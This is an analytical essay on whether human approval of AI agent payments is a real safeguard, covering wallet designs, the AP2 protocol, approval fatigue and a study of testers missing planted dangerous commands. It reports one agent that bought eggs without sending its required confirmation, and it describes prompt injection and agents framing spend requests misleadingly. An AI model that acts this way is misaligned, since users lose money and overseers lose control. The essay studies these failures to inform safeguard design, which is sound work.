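# Does human approval of AI agent payments protect anyone?

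## How an AI agent pays, and where a person is asked to approve

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out multi-step tasks by operating websites and other software. An agent payment is a payment that the agent prepares or starts on behalf of a person or business. The agent looks for the product, fills the basket and goes through the checkout, and the money usually comes from the user's own card. Most consumer agents require per-payment approval, which means a person must approve each payment before it goes through.

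People disagree about how much the approval rule protects users. Some think a person's approval is the safeguard that matters, since only the user knows what they wanted. Others think people approve almost everything without looking, and that an automated check would protect them better. The answer depends largely on what other checks a payment must pass, so it helps to follow one purchase from start to finish.

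### From instruction to charge

Link, a digital wallet owned by the payments company Stripe, gives the example of buying a shirt in the FAQ for its agent wallet. The user first connects the agent to the wallet, enters identification and payment details, and sets up a passkey (a login key stored on the user's device). The user then tells the agent to buy a large blue shirt from the retailer SSense. The agent finds one, adds it to the basket, goes to the checkout and sends Link a spend request, which specifies the seller and the amount to pay. Link treats this amount as a maximum.

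The user gets a notification and approves or refuses with a passkey, a face scan or a fingerprint. If the user does neither, the request expires and no charge follows. (The FAQ gives the time allowed as 30 minutes in one place and 10 in another.)

Once the user approves, Link places a hold on the user's card for the requested amount and gives the agent a one-time card number. This number is a payment token, which replaces the real card number and usually works for only one purchase, seller or amount. Stripe's launch post for the wallet, Hill's *Giving agents the ability to pay*, lists amount, currency and merchant as limits a token can carry. According to Exame's *Compras feitas por agentes de IA crescem 38 vezes em um mês* (2026), more than a million businesses accept Link directly, and there the agent can use the user's saved payment method instead of a one-time card.

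ChatGPT Wallet, OpenAI's equivalent, works much the same way, except that the card network issues the token. *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a stand-in card with its own number, security code and expiry date. Business Today's *Is OpenAI bringing ChatGPT Wallet to India?* reports that OpenAI also advises users to type their real card number into a separate form and never into the chat. These measures protect the user even if nobody reads the spend request carefully. An agent that never holds the real number cannot leak it, and a thief who steals a one-time card limited to a single $60 purchase can spend at most $60.

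The agent then enters the token at the checkout and the seller charges it. With Link, the final charge can be slightly below the approved maximum because some sellers calculate tax and shipping only at the end. Some sellers also reserve the money first and collect it later, within the seven days Link allows.

Finally, the card issuer, the bank behind the user's card, accepts or declines the charge. Banks and card networks keep evaluating these transactions after the user has approved them, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments*. OpenAI warns that fraud systems may flag legitimate agent purchases and decline or cancel them, according to Help Net Security's *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*. Other purchases never reach the issuer because the merchant blocks the agent. Amazon stops agents from buying on its site, Constantin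 reports, and United Airlines said in November 2026 that it would block them from booking tickets.

The person is therefore asked to approve once, after the seller's bot defences and before the token's limits and the issuer's fraud screening. This order makes the effect of approval harder to measure, because some of the bad payments that a careful user refuses would have failed a few seconds later anyway.

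### The approval rules in December 2026

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet on 13 November 2026 for its "dots", personal agents that take on continuing tasks for a user. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) presents a security check for every purchase as one of the wallet's distinguishing features. The user reviews the order, then completes a face or fingerprint scan. At first, only US subscribers to the expensive Pro plan could use the wallet. By 2 December, OpenAI had opened it to US subscribers on the cheaper Plus plan without changing the rule. "You review and approve every purchase," the company said that day, as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands Global Reach of AI Agents Dots to ChatGPT Subscribers*.

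Stripe's rule for Link is equally strict about who approves. The user must review each spend request and can't use a password instead of the biometric check, because Stripe believes only a human should be able to approve. The rule is less strict about what the user approves, since they approve the amount but not the product.

The rule applies well beyond Stripe's own customers. Konrad (2026), in *Data*, put the number of agents Link serves at about 200 in October. One is Muse, Meta's AI assistant. According to Exame, a Muse user connects a Link account and approves the amount of each purchase in the conversation. Anthropic's Claude Duet, an app for small businesses still in research preview, also buys through Link, and The Paypers' *Anthropic adds Stripe Link and MCP to Claude Duet* reports that the owner also approves each purchase.

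Neither OpenAI nor Stripe has relaxed its rule since launch, and Stripe's rule covers Muse purchases. As of early December 2026, both companies planned to offer advance limits but had not yet done so. A person would set limits on the amount, seller, category and period, and the agent could then pay within them without asking again.

Some smaller companies already let agents pay within limits the user sets. In November 2026 the payments firm Cashfree launched a prepaid wallet in India from which agents pay without asking each time. The user approves a budget, a number of payments and a duration for each task, then gets an alert whenever the agent pays (The Paypers, *Cashfree launches Cashfree Wallet for AI agent payments*). So far the wallet covers only bills. Navoka, an invitation-only agent from the payments company Wirex, has its own bank account and card. The user sets permitted merchants,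 countries and spending caps, and anything outside those limits needs the user's approval (The Paypers, *Wirex launches Navoka AI payments agent*).

Google's agentic checkout falls between the two arrangements. The user confirms a total, and the purchase goes through only if the final price is the same or lower. Business customers of another Stripe product, Treasury for agents, can decide when moving money requires human approval, according to The Paypers' *Stripe launches Treasury for AI agents*. So Link's strict rule looks like a choice about consumers and risk more than a technical necessity.

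### The two modes of the Agent Payments Protocol

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a technical standard, allows both arrangements and defines an approval more exactly than the product pages do. Its specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, uses mandates, which are digitally signed records of what the user authorised. Each purchase needs a checkout mandate, which covers the goods and goes to the seller, and a payment mandate, which covers the money and goes to the company that supplies the token (the "credential provider") and to the seller's payment processor. The seller signs the final basket, and both mandates contain a cryptographic hash of it, a short code that changes if anything in the basket changes. If an agent got approval for one basket and tried to pay for another, the codes would not match.

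In the direct mode, which the specification also calls "human present", the user approves the exact purchase:

1. The agent assembles the basket and the seller signs it.
2. A "trusted surface" displays the purchase to the user. This is a screen that must run on ordinary deterministic code, with no language model involved.
3. The user authenticates, for instance with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs both mandates.
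4. The credential provider verifies the payment mandate and issues a token.
5. The seller compares the checkout mandate with the current basket and starts the charge.

For the signature in the third step, AP2's *Flow Examples* allows the company that provides the agent to use its own key instead of the user's, provided the other parties trust that company. A seller who accepts such a signature relies on the provider's claim that the user approved.

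In the autonomous mode, called "human not present", the user approves limits in advance and leaves. The trusted surface signs "open" mandates that contain the limits and the agent's public key, so that no other program can use them. The specification recommends that these mandates expire as soon as the task allows. Later the agent assembles a basket, signs mandates for the exact purchase with its own key, and presents them together with the open ones. The seller and the credential provider then check, again in deterministic code, that the purchase satisfies every applicable limit. If a limit remains unresolved, either of them can return an error, which brings the user back to approve the exact purchase. The agent may not present another open mandate until it has received a rejection for the previous one. This keeps it from spending the same permission twice.

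In the direct mode, a valid cryptographic signature from the user's key shows that the user approved this basket, but not that they read it. In the autonomous mode, the cryptographic checks establish only that the purchase is within the limits. If the limit is $80 for "a blue shirt", many bad shirts would still pass.

### Ways a payment can be bad

When Visa and OpenAI announced their collaboration in June 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that banks and retailers worried that a customer might overspend, that the agent might buy the wrong item, or that the customer might deny having authorised the payment. To judge an approval rule, we need to divide these problems more finely, by cause, because a person looking at a spend request is much more likely to notice some kinds than others.

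- The agent misunderstood. It picks a medium shirt, or a train on the wrong Friday. Nobody intends any harm, and a user who can see the size or the date can spot the mistake.

- An attacker deceived the agent through prompt injection, which is text planted in a web page or message that an agent mistakes for instructions. A product page might contain a hidden line that sends agents to a dearer version or a different shop. The user never saw that page and has only the spend request to go on, and the same agent may have supplied its wording. AP2 takes this seriously enough to treat the agent itself as a potential attacker.

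- The seller is fraudulent. The agent did what the user wanted and the request describes the order accurately, but the goods are fake or never arrive. Spotting this takes knowledge of the seller, and a card network that has seen other buyers' complaints is more likely to have it than the user is.

- Someone else controls the account. A thief who has broken into the user's agent can send spend requests but cannot supply the user's face. The user sees a request out of nowhere and has only to refuse it or ignore it. The protection fails if the thief has managed to register a device of their own, or if the user approves out of habit.

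- The user would regret the purchase. The seller is honest and the agent followed its instructions, and the user simply should not have bought the thing. Fraud screening does not look for this. Second thoughts at the moment of approval might help, though the person having them is the one who wanted the purchase a few minutes earlier.

The kinds can overlap, as when planted text leads an agent to a fraudulent shop. Duplicate charges and charges above the approved amount arise after the user has approved, so careful reading can't prevent them. A token that works only once and up to a fixed sum often stops such charges.

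### What makes a safeguard meaningful

A check on agent payments is a meaningful safeguard if it stops a larger share of bad payments than of good ones, and stops some bad payments that nothing else would have stopped. Three rates measure this. The catch rate is the share of bad requests that the check stops. The false alarm rate is the share of good requests that it stops. The added catch rate is the share it stops of the bad requests that all the other checks miss.

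Suppose an agent sends 1,000 spend requests, of which 980 are good and 20 are bad. The user refuses 49 of the good ones and 10 of the bad ones. The false alarm rate is 49/980, or 5%, and the catch rate is 10/20, or 50%. This user is ten times as likely to refuse a bad request as a good one, which easily meets the first condition.

Now add the other checks: the token's limits, the issuer's fraud screening, and perhaps a classifier, a model that judges each proposed action and lets it through, blocks it or refers it to a person. Suppose that together they would stop 12 of the 20 bad payments. The 20 then divide like this:

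| | Other checks would stop it | Other checks would miss it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| User refuses | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| User approves | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Total | 12 | 8 | 20 |

The user refuses two of the eight bad payments that the other checks miss, so the added catch rate is 2/8, or 25%. If the company removed the approval step, two more bad payments would go through in every thousand requests, not the ten that the catch rate alone might suggest.

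A check can fail on either condition. A user who refuses one request in twenty at random will stop one of the 20 bad payments on average, but the catch rate and the false alarm rate are both 5%, which is no better than chance. A user who refuses only payments the issuer would have declined anyway may have a high catch rate and still add no protection.

Requests that expire also count, as false alarms if the user wanted the shirt but missed the notification, and as catches if a thief made the request while the user was asleep. Approval can therefore stop a payment from a hijacked account even if the user never notices the request, but it can't catch a wrong size or a planted instruction that way.

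The user's added catch rate also depends on how good the other checks are. If a better classifier caught the two payments that only the user had refused, that rate would drop to zero, even though the user was as careful as before.

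## The case for a person approving every payment

If an agent is about to buy a medium shirt for a user who asked for a large, the token's limits and the issuer's fraud screening won't stop it. Defenders of per-payment approval think that many bad payments are like this one, and that the user is best placed to stop them.

### Who supports the rule, and why

In September 2025, OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, a feature for buying from selected shops inside ChatGPT. It justified requiring approval by saying that users stay in control because "they explicitly confirm each step before any action is taken." OpenAI dropped Instant Checkout in March 2026 (Ortutay and Sweet, *Visa thinks it’s a great idea for AI agents to shop*, 2026) but kept the approval rule for ChatGPT Wallet. Each approval there also serves as a record of what the user authorised the agent to buy, according to The Paypers.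 Engadget's *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (2026) adds that such records could help with disputes.

Stripe gives a narrower reason for the biometric check in Link: "only a human in the loop can approve spend requests." This justifies keeping software from approving its own requests, but doesn't address how well the human will judge them. Luke Gebb, American Express's head of global innovation, said that cardholders could use their Amex cards in ChatGPT Wallet while reviewing and approving each purchase, which describes the product more than it argues for approval.

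Bank of America takes the broadest position, that a human should approve money leaving an account. Its chief executive, Brian Moynihan, told CNBC on 14 October 2026 that the bank was working with AI providers to ensure this, according to IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts*. The bank is limiting agents' access to deposits until it has worked out who is liable for payments the agents authorise.

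Banks also have a commercial reason to slow agents down, because an agent could move a customer's idle cash into an account that pays more interest. The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts* reports that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn nothing, and that paying 3% on them would cost the three banks $47 billion a year. Moynihan may still be right, but his bank would benefit from the rule even if it protected nobody. The article adds that regulators have privately welcomed the banks' restrictions, but those restrictions keep agents out of bank accounts, which is a stricter policy than asking a person to approve each card purchase.

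OpenAI and Stripe both plan to offer limits set in advance, so their statements support approval only at this stage. A more general case rests on four arguments, and a reader can accept some of them without the others.

### Only the user knows what the user wanted

Suppose someone who hates short sleeves asks an agent for a large blue shirt but doesn't mention sleeves. The agent finds one with short sleeves, from an honest seller at a fair price. Neither a classifier nor the bank would have a reason to block the purchase, but the user would refuse it at a glance.

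The argument is that whether a purchase is right depends partly on preferences the user never stated, which nobody else can reliably know. Other checks can compare the purchase with the user's instruction or shopping history, but these may not fully reflect what the user wants. If this is correct, the user will catch some bad payments that pass every other check, so the user's added catch rate will be above zero.

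The second premise is convincing for the sleeves but much less so for the size, because software can compare "large" with "medium", possibly more reliably than a person glancing at a phone. The argument therefore covers only some "wrong item" mistakes.

It also depends on the user seeing the relevant detail. ChatGPT Wallet shows the items, but a Link user approves only the amount, so even a careful user who read just the spend request could miss the sleeves.

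### Consent has to come from a person

A classifier might predict with 99% confidence that a user would want a shirt, but the user still hasn't agreed to buy it. Similarly, a man with an old bicycle may know that his neighbour would gladly pay $100 for it, but that doesn't entitle him to take $100 from the neighbour's wallet and leave the bicycle on the porch.

This case assumes that spending someone's money requires their agreement, and that agreeing is something a person does, which others can't do for them by predicting it. Both premises are hard to dispute. Card networks already apply something like the first. Jack Forestell, Visa's chief product and strategy officer, told Ortutay and Sweet that in disputes over agent purchases Visa will keep asking whether the consumer really intended to buy. A recorded approval is direct evidence of that intent, though its legal effect is a separate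 matter.

However, the premises don't show that a person must approve *every* payment. Someone who sets up a monthly gym payment has consented to payments they will never look at, and so has someone who sets limits for an agent in advance. The argument rules out an agent that spends based only on a prediction, which few people propose.

Defenders can reply that consent gets weaker as the limits get wider. A user who allows "up to $80 for clothes" has not considered any particular shirt, so the agent still has to predict what the user would accept.

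That is an argument about degree. It favours narrow limits, and it favours per-payment approval where narrow limits are hard to write.

### The user has not read the planted text

A check on an agent's payments is most useful when the checker and the agent make different mistakes, as a person and an agent are likely to. Prompt injection, for example, works on an agent because the agent reads the page. A hidden line that directs agents to a more expensive shop has no direct effect on a user who never sees it. A second language model brought in to check the first might read the same page and be misled by the same line.

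This works only if the spend request doesn't repeat the deception. If the agent tells the user, "Your usual shop has sold out, and this one is $12 more," the user hears the attacker's story from a source they trust. Link handles approval in its own system, but the agent still supplies the request. AP2's direct mode offers better protection because the seller signs the basket and ordinary code displays it, but the user still has to recognise that the shop or the price is wrong.

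A program that checks only the seller's identity and the price also has this advantage, because it never reads the planted text. The argument for human approval is therefore strongest when the alternative is another language model that reads everything the agent reads.

### If nobody answers, nobody pays

The remaining argument is that if something breaks, no payment is made, which engineers call failing safe. This assumes that the agent has no other way to pay, that the wallet withholds the payment token until it receives an approval, and that only a person can give one. Under those conditions, no payment goes through if the user's phone dies, a notification is lost or the agent fails to request approval. If the agent instead paid first and sent an alert afterwards, a user who missed the alert would already have lost the money.

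Stripe's biometric rule supports the last of those assumptions, because an agent could type a password it had seen but could not supply a fingerprint. Link also cancels outstanding spend requests and one-time cards when the user disconnects the agent.

Failing to pay can also harm the user, for example through a late fee or a missed train ticket. But the user can often try again, whereas recovering money from a fraudulent seller may take weeks or be impossible.

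A well-known failure shows why the agent should have no other way to pay. In February 2025 Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist, tested Operator, an OpenAI agent that used a web browser for the user. He asked it to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered" and gave it his logins for grocery delivery services, where he had saved his credit cards. Operator found eggs for $5.99 on the site Mercato, which had a $20 minimum order. Fowler said it could add more eggs to check the final price. Instead, it switched to the delivery service Instacart, went quiet, and bought a dozen eggs there. The charge was $31.43, according to the AI Incident Database's *Instacart* page.

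OpenAI already required Operator to get the user's confirmation before a purchase, but enforcement depended on the model itself sending the request. Operator didn't send one, and Instacart charged the card it had on file. OpenAI told The Washington Post that Operator had fallen short of its safeguards, and that the company was examining why the agent "occasionally doesn't send confirmations."

OpenAI promised stricter confirmation requirements and better detection of ambiguous instructions. ChatGPT's later agent mode prompts the user for permission before a purchase, and OpenAI trained it to refuse bank transfers, according to AARP, the US organisation for older people. Those measures rely on the model's behaviour. With ChatGPT Wallet, the card network issues a token only after the user's security check, so an agent that skips the permission prompt cannot pay through the wallet.

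The old mistake is still possible wherever an agent can log in to a shop that has a saved card. IBTimes UK reports that some customers have given agents their banking usernames and passwords. A wallet's approval screen does not protect against what an agent does with those credentials.

### Would shoppers tire of approving?

One objection is approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention as they are asked to approve one request after another. Defenders can answer that researchers have measured it mostly on technical commands, and that purchases are different. A programmer may be asked dozens of times in an afternoon to approve commands that take effort to understand. A shopper asked to approve $140 headphones knows roughly what headphones cost and will have to pay for them.

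Agent purchases are rare so far. According to Dellinger's *ChatGPT Is Ready to Reach Into Your Wallet*, Uber counted four rides and 500 Uber Eats orders from agents in the last week of October 2026, out of roughly 320 million rides and deliveries, or fewer than two per million. DoorDash's chief executive put its total at "maybe several hundred orders." But these are company-wide totals, so a few enthusiasts could still be approving several purchases a day.

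How often each user approves payments matters more, and Visa's own expectations count against the defenders on this point. Forestell expects people to approve most agent purchases at first, then asks us to imagine someone doing so a thousand times, until the agent offers to stop checking. Reaching a thousand approvals would take about 19 years at one purchase a week, but a little over three months at ten a day. The defenders' reply to concerns about fatigue is therefore good for someone who approves one purchase a week but poor for someone who approves ten a day.

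Some purchases are also harder to judge than others. A grocery order may need only one approval but contain forty items, and few people will check each one against what they meant to buy. Forrester's *Consumers Aren’t Ready To Delegate Payments To AI Agents* found that the few people comfortable with autonomous payments mainly want them for routine purchases, cheap items or transactions under strict preset rules. If users let agents make those purchases within limits set in advance, the remaining approval requests would be rarer and easier to take seriously. A defender of human approval could welcome that, but would no longer be arguing that a person should approve every payment.

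### What the public wants

Surveys show broad unease about agents that spend without asking. In a survey published in October 2026 by the American Bankers Association, a trade group, 77% of respondents were worried about letting AI pay for things or handle other financial transactions for them, and 61% were unlikely to let an agent autonomously manage their bank balances in the next 12 months. Dellinger reports the 77% figure without a sample size. Neither question was specifically about approving each purchase.

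FIS's *U.S. Adults Would Let AI Protect Their Money Before Letting AI Spend* (2026) reports that half of respondents wanted to approve every transaction an AI assistant makes, while 57% were comfortable with an assistant flagging or freezing a suspicious charge without asking. FIS, which sells technology to banks, ran the survey with the research firm Kantar. Many people would apparently let software stop a payment on its own but not make one, which fits a rule that blocks payments unless a person approves them.

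Yet 55% were also comfortable with an assistant paying a recurring bill they had previously approved. This is a simple form of advance permission, so people who support approval may not always want to approve each payment. Among millennials, 61% said they were ready to hand day-to-day money management to an assistant, compared with 3% of people aged 70 or older.

These answers show what customers will accept, but not how many bad requests they would refuse, because a person can sincerely want the final say and still tap "approve" without reading. SEON, a fraud prevention company, surveyed 2,026 US adults online in October 2026, and 43% said they lacked confidence in judging whether an agent's request is legitimate, according to The Paypers' *SEON survey on consumer trust in AI agents*.

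The people most uneasy about agents were also the least confident that they could judge a payment request. Of the baby boomers in the survey, 65% were uncomfortable with an agent using their card details for a purchase they had requested, and 61% had little or no confidence that they could tell a legitimate request from a bad one. Among millennials, the figures were 34% and 28%. Self-reported confidence is a poor guide to skill, so the boomers may be better at this than they think. But an approval screen, even if it gives them the control they asked for, doesn't by itself help them tell which requests to refuse.

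## The case that approval is mostly for show

Some researchers and security practitioners think approval prompts protect people much less than they appear to. Most reached this view by studying programming agents, government software or aircraft. Only a few have written about payments, so not all of their arguments apply to someone buying a shirt.

### Three claims that need different evidence

Critics often claim all at once that approval adds little to other checks, is less reliable than a classifier, and does harm.

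Anthropic's researchers wrote that rules requiring people to approve every action will create friction "without necessarily producing safety benefits," according to *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, an article in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber. Ou (2026) goes further in *Confirmation Fatigue and the Protocol Gap in Agentic AI Oversight*, arguing that people tire of confirming, so asking them about each action is no more secure than not asking.

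Anthropic also holds that approval is less reliable than a classifier, at least for its programming agent, Claude Code. In August, Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that a classifier would review the agent's actions by default in place of the user. It said the classifier had matched or beaten human review on every measure it tested, and in October it said it would extend the arrangement to most Claude apps. Anthropic gains from fewer interruptions as well as fewer accidents, and it reports that business customers using the classifier ship about 25% more code changes.

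The claim that approval does harm comes mainly from academics. Green (2021) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that human oversight shields bad software from criticism. Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how people get blamed for machines they barely control. Passi and Singh's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) applies both ideas to AI agents.

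Any of these claims can be true without the others. In the earlier example of 20 bad payments, the user stopped fewer than the other checks did, but two of those the user refused would have got past everything else. So Anthropic could be right about classifiers, and a wallet could still stop more bad payments by keeping human approval. Approval could also add nothing and take only a few seconds. Green thinks oversight would do harm even if it worked, because the people who chose the system would still escape responsibility for it.

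### Why approving becomes automatic

The argument from habit is that people who use a reliable agent learn to approve its requests without reading them. If 99 requests in 100 are fine, a user who reads carefully finds nothing wrong 99 times, and a user who approves without reading gets the same purchases sooner. After a few months, approving is a reflex, and the user approves the one bad request without reading it too. Passi and Singh point out that a very reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because its users grow complacent.

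Shuttle's *Consent-Based AI Payments* (2026) argues that someone who approves 50 tiny purchases a day stops reading the prompts, and that a compromised agent could exploit this by making a run of small, legitimate purchases before a larger bad one. Shuttle offers no evidence that anyone approves 50 purchases a day, and the order counts from Uber and DoorDash suggest that hardly anyone does yet.

Ou compares approval prompts with the alerts sent to corporate security teams, which receive an average of 4,484 a day and ignore 67% of them. This is a weaker argument against payment approval than it looks, because a spend request expires if the user ignores it, whereas an attack continues if an analyst ignores the alert. The user loses money by approving requests out of habit, not by ignoring them.

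Programmers seem to want fewer prompts as they gain experience. Resilient Cyber reports that newer users of Claude Code let it run without asking permission about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by their 750th session. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Instead of approving actions in advance, they watch the agent and step in. Shoppers can't easily do the same, because a purchase usually goes through in one charge, and after that they can only ask for a refund.

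### What the approver can't see

A user who reads every word of an approval request can still approve a bad payment if the request leaves out the problem. This argument from ignorance applies even when the user is alert and careful.

According to Shuttle, the agent decides what the prompt includes, how to frame the offer and when to ask. An agent could get approval by writing "40% off, limited stock" and leaving out the subscription that starts next month. Patel (2026), in *Authorization Before Autonomy*, adds that an agent can split a risky action into steps that each look reasonable. A support supervisor might approve a change to an account without knowing that someone had steered the agent towards it several messages earlier.

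Shuttle's claim that every agent payment system works like this is too broad. AP2's direct mode removes the display from the agent's control, much as Shuttle itself recommends. The argument from ignorance applies to particular screens, and a company can answer it by building a better one.

But more information doesn't always help. Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust an algorithm's recommendations more, even when the recommendations were wrong, and another in which showing people how a model worked made them worse at spotting its errors. Adding information also conflicts with the argument from habit, because a screen long enough to reveal every problem takes longer to read, and a busy user is more likely to skip it.

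### A reason not to build better controls

According to the argument from displacement, an approval button can reduce the pressure on a company to build more expensive controls. When customers and regulators worry about agents spending money, the company can point to the button to reassure them. The argument holds only if the button does reassure them and the company would otherwise have done more.

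When OpenAI introduced ChatGPT's agent mode in 2025, it acknowledged new risks and told users "you're always in control," because the agent would ask permission before taking consequential actions. Passi and Singh object that this treats the user as the safety mechanism. They argue that oversight requires users to know enough about the system, see what it is doing, have real control over it and be able to intervene in time. A Link user can stop a payment by refusing it, but approves an amount without approving the product.

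It is harder to show that approval replaces other safeguards in the case of payments. It has clearly not replaced one-time card numbers or card issuers' fraud screening. It seems more likely to replace safeguards against mistakes that cost only the user money, such as ordering the wrong size, because the wallet company has little money at stake.

The history of OpenAI's Operator agent fits the argument a little better. After Operator bought eggs without approval, OpenAI took until November 2026 to launch a wallet that requires approval before it pays. But a wallet also needs agreements with card networks, so the delay may have had other causes.

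### How much of Green's argument applies to shoppers

Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made by software alone, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human input. He argues that none of these approaches works reliably, because people are bad at knowing when to overrule an algorithm. London police checking live facial recognition matches judged them correct at three times the true rate. When American judges overruled software that recommended releasing defendants, they typically made worse decisions. Training people to resist automation helps somewhat but doesn't solve the problem.

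Green traces this to governments buying an algorithm because it predicts better than their officials, then asking those same officials to catch its mistakes.

Green also argues that oversight rules make bad software acceptable. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court had doubts about a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, but let judges use it because they could disregard the score. Green thinks the court should have asked whether the program was good enough to use at all. He says officials and vendors can praise the algorithm when it does well and blame the operator when it doesn't.

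Several steps of this argument also apply when people spend their own money. Shoppers may well defer to an agent that has been right many times, and a company can advertise an agent's skill while reminding users that they approved the purchase.

The mismatch applies only partly to shopping. An official checking a risk score is second-guessing a prediction about a stranger, while a shopper checking a shirt knows best what they like. But a shopper judging whether an unfamiliar seller is honest is much more like Green's official, because a card network can probably judge that better.

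The stakes also differ, since a judge who wrongly overrules the software sends a defendant to jail, while a shopper who wrongly refuses a shirt usually just gets it late. Unlike many officials, shoppers have a personal reason to check, because they lose their own money when they approve a bad payment. And nobody forces them to use an agent, so Green's worries about due process mostly don't apply.

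Green wants government agencies to justify using an algorithm, show by experiment that people can oversee it, and then get public approval. He doesn't conclude that governments should remove the human and let the algorithm decide. Similarly, a wallet company would show that its users refuse bad requests before presenting user approval as a safeguard.

### Taking the blame

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish uses "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had limited control over it. Blaming that person protects the technology's reputation.

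One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators made the accident worse by shutting off pumps, but the control room had no direct indicator of how much cooling water was in a crucial tank. Within two weeks, a newspaper blamed human error in a front-page headline. Another case is the 2018 crash in which a Volvo that Uber was testing with its self-driving software killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software misidentified the pedestrian, and the car's built-in emergency braking was off while the software drove. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges.

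Elish also gives a case in which the operators escaped blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses while its display showed that it had delivered no dose. The technicians had no way of knowing about the overdoses, and the blame went to the manufacturer.

Approval can shift blame to the customer even when it doesn't change what the agent does. When Operator bought the eggs, the customer had approved nothing, and OpenAI admitted that its product had fallen short. If a prompt had appeared and the customer had tapped "approve" without noticing the $31.43 total, the agent would have made much the same mistake, but many people would have blamed the customer.

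Shoppers have more control than most of the people in Elish's cases. The pilots of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009, had less than five minutes to respond amid alarms and contradictory readings. A Link user has at least 10 minutes and can stop the payment by doing nothing. A closer match is Tesla's 2015 proposal that drivers "sign off" on an automated lane change by operating the turn signal. Like a shopper, the driver would have a real veto but might know little about what the software had missed.

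Elish writes about public blame rather than legal liability, and her cases were national news. But she warns that people who believe they are at fault may not use their legal rights. That could easily happen with payments, since someone who approved a payment for a fake shirt may feel foolish and never call the bank.

### What the critics would do about payments

Few of these critics would let agents spend without any human involvement. Patel, who works in digital commerce for large companies, calls human approval incomplete, not obsolete, and wants firms to limit what each agent can do before giving it more freedom. Shuttle would have sellers sign the details of each offer, and would require extra verification, such as a fingerprint or a second person's approval, only for new sellers, recurring charges and large sums. Ou called approval equivalent to no approval, but still wants a person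 to approve financial transfers because they are hard to reverse.

Anthropic has the strongest case of any company for replacing people in programming, yet it advises programmers to review high-stakes changes themselves, and its small-business app Claude Duet still asks the owner to approve each purchase.

Some critics have something to sell. Shuttle, which makes payment software for platforms and AI agents, says in its article that the industry lacks roughly that kind of infrastructure. Resilient Cyber sells sponsorships that reach security executives. OpenAI and Stripe, however, have an interest in defending approval, since it may reassure customers who would otherwise never connect a card.

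### What a 97% approval rate shows

The weakest step in the case is the one critics use most, the inference that high approval rates show users aren't really checking. Resilient Cyber cites Anthropic's figure that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts and concludes that the human check is a formality. Anthropic later put the figure at 97% and said that such a high rate suggests many users click through by reflex, though it acknowledged that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

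That concession matters a great deal. Suppose an agent sends 1,000 spend requests, of which 30 are bad, and three users each approve 970 of them:

| User | Bad requests refused | Good requests refused | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spots every bad request | 30 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Refuses 30 at random | about 1 | about 29 | 3% | 3% |
| Refuses only good requests | 0 | 30 | 0% | 3.1% |

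All three reviewers have a 97% approval rate. One makes every decision correctly, one doesn't look at the payments, and one rejects 30 good purchases without stopping any bad payments.

We can judge a user by their approval rate only if we also know how many requests were bad. Suppose a user refused 30 of 1,000 requests. If 100 were bad, the user caught at most 30% of them. If only 10 were bad, the user refused at least 20 good ones, and the criticism should be that they refuse too much.

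Regulators have made a similar inference. Green describes European and British guidance that treats a decision as fully automated if the human agrees with the algorithm too often. If a similar rule required users to refuse at least 10% of spend requests, the perfect reviewer in the table would have to turn down 70 good purchases.

Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its permission prompts, so they clearly don't approve everything. The gap doesn't prove that they read permission prompts less carefully, because a plan is more likely to need changes than a routine command is to be dangerous. The comparison may also help the case for payment approval. People seem willing to reject plans, and "Is this the shirt you want?" resembles a question about a plan. "Is this seller genuine?" is closer to asking whether a command is safe, and users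 rarely reject those prompts.

Measuring attention directly requires slipping in a request known to be bad and counting how many people refuse it. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers.

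## Whether people notice a bad request

Anthropic hired the testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked with Claude Code in a test environment instead of on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving did no damage, because only the text had changed.

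The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, a catch rate of 13.6%. Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

### What the testers added to the classifier

Anthropic also reported that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only 6 that the classifier allowed. Subtraction gives the other two combinations:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
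|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The classifier alone stopped 89.0% of the dangerous commands. Adding the testers' refusals brings the total to 943, or 89.6%.

The testers refused 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed, or about 5%, compared with about 13.6% of dangerous commands overall. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have refused roughly 16 of the 116. If the 1,053 tests were independent, chance would produce a shortfall this large less than 1% of the time. But if the testers saw only a few different commands, a single command that nearly everyone approved could explain it. Either way, some dangerous commands apparently look harmless to both people and software.

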